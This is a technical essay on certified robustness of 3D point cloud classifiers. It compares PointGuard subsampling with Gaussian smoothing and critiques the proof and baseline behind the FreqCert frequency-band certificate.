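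Certifying displacement doesn't require voting. *3DVerifier* (2022) bounds the network's output by replacing its nonlinear steps with linear limits. Schuchardt and colleagues cite an average certified displacement of 0.959 for this tool on PointNet, but note that it cannot handle DGCNN. That average doesn't show what fraction of clouds the tool certifies at a given displacement.

### Converting displacement into a number of points

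To compare Gaussian smoothing with PointGuard, Liu and colleagues converted its certified radius into a number of modified points. If no two positions in the allowed space are more than λ apart, modifying r points produces a squared displacement of at most rλ². A certified radius δ therefore covers

⌊δ²/λ²⌋

modified points. On ModelNet40, λ is 2√3, the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2, so λ² is 12. Zhang and colleagues use the same conversion.

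At the noise level Liu and colleagues chose, σ = 0.5, this conversion can't certify even one modified point. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, that label's true share is at least 99.87%, as in PointGuard. This share gives a radius of about 1.51. The radius squared is 2.27, and dividing by 12 gives 0.19, which rounds down to zero.

Certifying one point would take a radius of 3.46. With σ = 0.5, that radius requires that no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion get another label, and showing this would take over four trillion unanimous votes. More noise would reduce the number of votes needed, but with 10,000 votes, σ would have to be about 1.15, more than half the width of the cube. Certifying 30 points with the same number of votes would take a σ of about 6.3, and no shape would be recognizable under that much noise.

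Any network would therefore have given the 0% that Liu and colleagues report for Gaussian smoothing at 30 modified points. The conversion slightly favors Gaussian smoothing, because it keeps the attacker inside the cube, while PointGuard's attacker may put a point anywhere. But the conversion tests Gaussian smoothing only against attacks that move points a long way. The table compares the two certificates on a cloud of 2,048 points, assuming exact vote shares of 90% and 10% for both, subsets of 16 points for PointGuard and σ = 0.5 for the noise.

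| Attack | Points modified | Total displacement | PointGuard (up to 64 points) | Gaussian smoothing (below 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point crosses the cube | 1 | 3.46 | covered | not covered |
| 30 points move by 0.1 | 30 | 0.55 | covered | covered |
| Every point moves by 0.01 | 2,048 | 0.45 | not covered | covered |

Liu and colleagues conclude that subsampling outperforms additive noise for building provably robust point cloud classifiers. Their experiment supports this for attackers who can move a few points anywhere, but not for attackers who move every point slightly.

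### Voting over frequency bands

Zhou and colleagues tried to certify total displacement by voting over subsets, without adding noise. Their method, FreqCert, chooses the subsets with a graph Fourier transform, which describes a shape as a combination of wave-like patterns. It works as follows on a cloud of 1,024 points:

1. Connect each point to its nearest neighbours, giving closer pairs a stronger connection.
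2. Compute the wave patterns of the resulting graph and keep the 128 that vary most slowly across the surface. They are numbered from 0 to 127, and each number is called a frequency.
3. Find each point's dominant frequency, the pattern that is strongest at that point.
4. Divide the frequencies into 32 bands. For each band, draw 128 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency is near the centre of the band.
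5. Classify the 32 subsets and take a vote.

The subsets overlap. They have 4,096 places for 1,024 points, so a point is in four subsets on average.

The idea behind the certificate is that a small movement should rarely change a point's dominant frequency. Let κ be the largest number of subsets that any point can be in. If q points change their dominant frequency, Zhou and colleagues count at most κq affected subsets. A majority of 32 can survive 15 changed votes, so they set q to 15/κ, rounded down. Since κ is at least four, q is at most three. Their main theorem gives the certified displacement as

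R = (Δλ·√K / 8) · √(g₁² + … + g²_{q+1}),

where K is 128 and Δλ is the gap between two neighbouring eigenvalues of the graph at position K. The g values are the smallest "spectral margins" in the cloud. A point's margin measures how far its dominant frequency is from the centre of a band.

With DGCNN as the base classifier, FreqCert's reported certified accuracy on ModelNet40 stayed above zero up to a displacement of 0.12, while Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified nothing beyond 0.02. If all 1,024 points move equally, a displacement of 0.12 moves each point by less than 0.004.

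### Does the proof support the certificate?

FreqCert's theorem has a basic flaw: it assumes that a subset keeps its label as long as no point enters or leaves it. The points that stay may also have moved, and the base classifier receives their new coordinates, so the label can change. The assumption holds for PointGuard and PointCert because their unaffected subsets are identical before and after the attack.

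Suppose the base classifier labels a subset "chair" if its coordinates match the original ones exactly and "stool" otherwise. If all points move by a millionth of a unit and keep their dominant frequencies, the 32 subsets have the same members as before, but all 32 votes switch to "stool". A real network is less sensitive, but the theorem assumes no limit on its sensitivity. The full proof, in an extended version of the paper, does not fill this gap. Zhou and colleagues argue that the assignments stay the same and then conclude directly that the prediction does too.

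One way to repair the argument would be to bound how fast the network's output can change. The certificate would then depend on that bound, which is often very loose for general-purpose networks such as DGCNN.

The proof also doesn't account for the random draw of subsets. Two runs on the same untouched cloud can select different points and produce different votes. Fixing the seed would prevent this only if every point's selection probability stayed exactly the same. If one point changes its dominant frequency, the probabilities of the other points in the band change too, because they must add up to one. The draw may then select different points throughout the subset. The theorem allows up to q such changes but counts only the subsets that contain the changed points.

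The proof also analyses a different quantity from the one the algorithm uses. In the algorithm, a point's dominant frequency depends only on the wave patterns, which come from the graph. Moving any point changes the graph, which may change the patterns everywhere. The proof keeps the patterns fixed and accounts only for how a point's own movement affects its response to them. It also assumes a minimum gap between the strongest pattern at a point and the next strongest, but two patterns can be almost equally strong, and then a tiny movement could swap their order.

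There are simpler errors as well:

- **The radius is too large.** The proof allows each point to move by g·Δλ/(4√K). Combining these limits puts √K in the denominator of the radius, but the theorem has it in the numerator. With K = 128, the stated radius is 64 times what the proof's own limits imply, so 0.12 would become less than 0.002.
- **The vote margin is missing.** Fifteen votes can switch safely only if all 32 subsets originally agreed. If the vote was 20 to 12, five are enough to change the result.
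- **A key inequality is false.** The proof uses 2x + x² < x/2 for small movements x, but this is never true for a positive x.
- **Many margins are zero.** The printed formula measures the distance to the nearest band centre. With 32 bands the centres are at frequencies 2, 6, 10 and so on, so a point whose dominant frequency is one of these has a margin of zero. Four such points are enough to make the radius zero, and a typical cloud probably has hundreds. One sentence in the paper instead defines the margin by the distance to any *other* band, which would avoid this.

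The reported certified accuracies are therefore not lower bounds on accuracy under attack. FreqCert may still be useful as a defense, even without a proof. Against a standard gradient attack with a total displacement of 1.25, it was 78.9% accurate with PointNet, compared with 74.8% for DUP-Net and 74.1% for IF-Defense. Zhou and colleagues do not describe adapting the attack to the frequency bands or the vote. A natural next test would be the attack in *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022), which changes a cloud through the same kind of transform that FreqCert uses to form its subsets.

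### An unusually weak baseline

The comparison with Gaussian smoothing is also doubtful. At σ = 0.5, certifying a displacement of 0.02 requires only 51.6% of the votes. The baseline fails beyond 0.02, so almost no correct label can have won much more than half the votes. With 60% of the votes, the certified displacement would be 0.127, which is more than FreqCert's reported maximum.

Liu and colleagues got a very different result with the same noise level on the same dataset. They chose σ = 0.5 because it made Gaussian smoothing about as accurate without an attack as PointGuard, which labelled at least 73.4% of the clouds correctly. In the comparison with FreqCert, Gaussian smoothing's certified accuracy was close to zero throughout. The experiments used different networks and numbers of points, but a difference in training is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues do not report training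 the baseline on noisy clouds, and a network not trained on such noise may label noisy copies almost at random.

They also say FreqCert is, to their knowledge, the first certificate for point clouds under continuous displacement. Several earlier methods already covered this case, including the Gaussian smoothing that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline. Schuchardt and colleagues certified displacements of up to 0.8, which is more than six times FreqCert's maximum if the clouds in the two experiments have a similar scale.

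### Adding noise to the subsets

PointGuard could probably cover small shifts of every point if it added Gaussian noise to each random subset before classifying it. None of these groups reports trying this, but the existing proofs suggest that the same votes would support both a certificate for small shifts and PointGuard's current certificate for a limited number of points. The current certificate would still hold because it allows any base classifier, including one that adds noise first.

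The second certificate would limit how far each point may move. If no point moves by more than e, a subset of k points has a total displacement of at most e√k. The Gaussian bound then applies to every subset, and averaging over subsets doesn't weaken it, because the bound is a convex function of the vote share. The label is safe if

e < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√k.

With noise of σ = 0.05, subsets of 16 points and 90% of the votes, every point could move by up to 0.016. If the defender added the same noise to the whole cloud of 2,048 points and got the same share of votes, the limit would be 0.0014. The advantage would be smaller in practice because 16 noisy points are harder to recognize than 2,048, so the winning class would get fewer votes. That would also reduce the number of arbitrary changes that PointGuard can certify. Certifying against an attack that shifts every point and also replaces a few would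 need a joint calculation.
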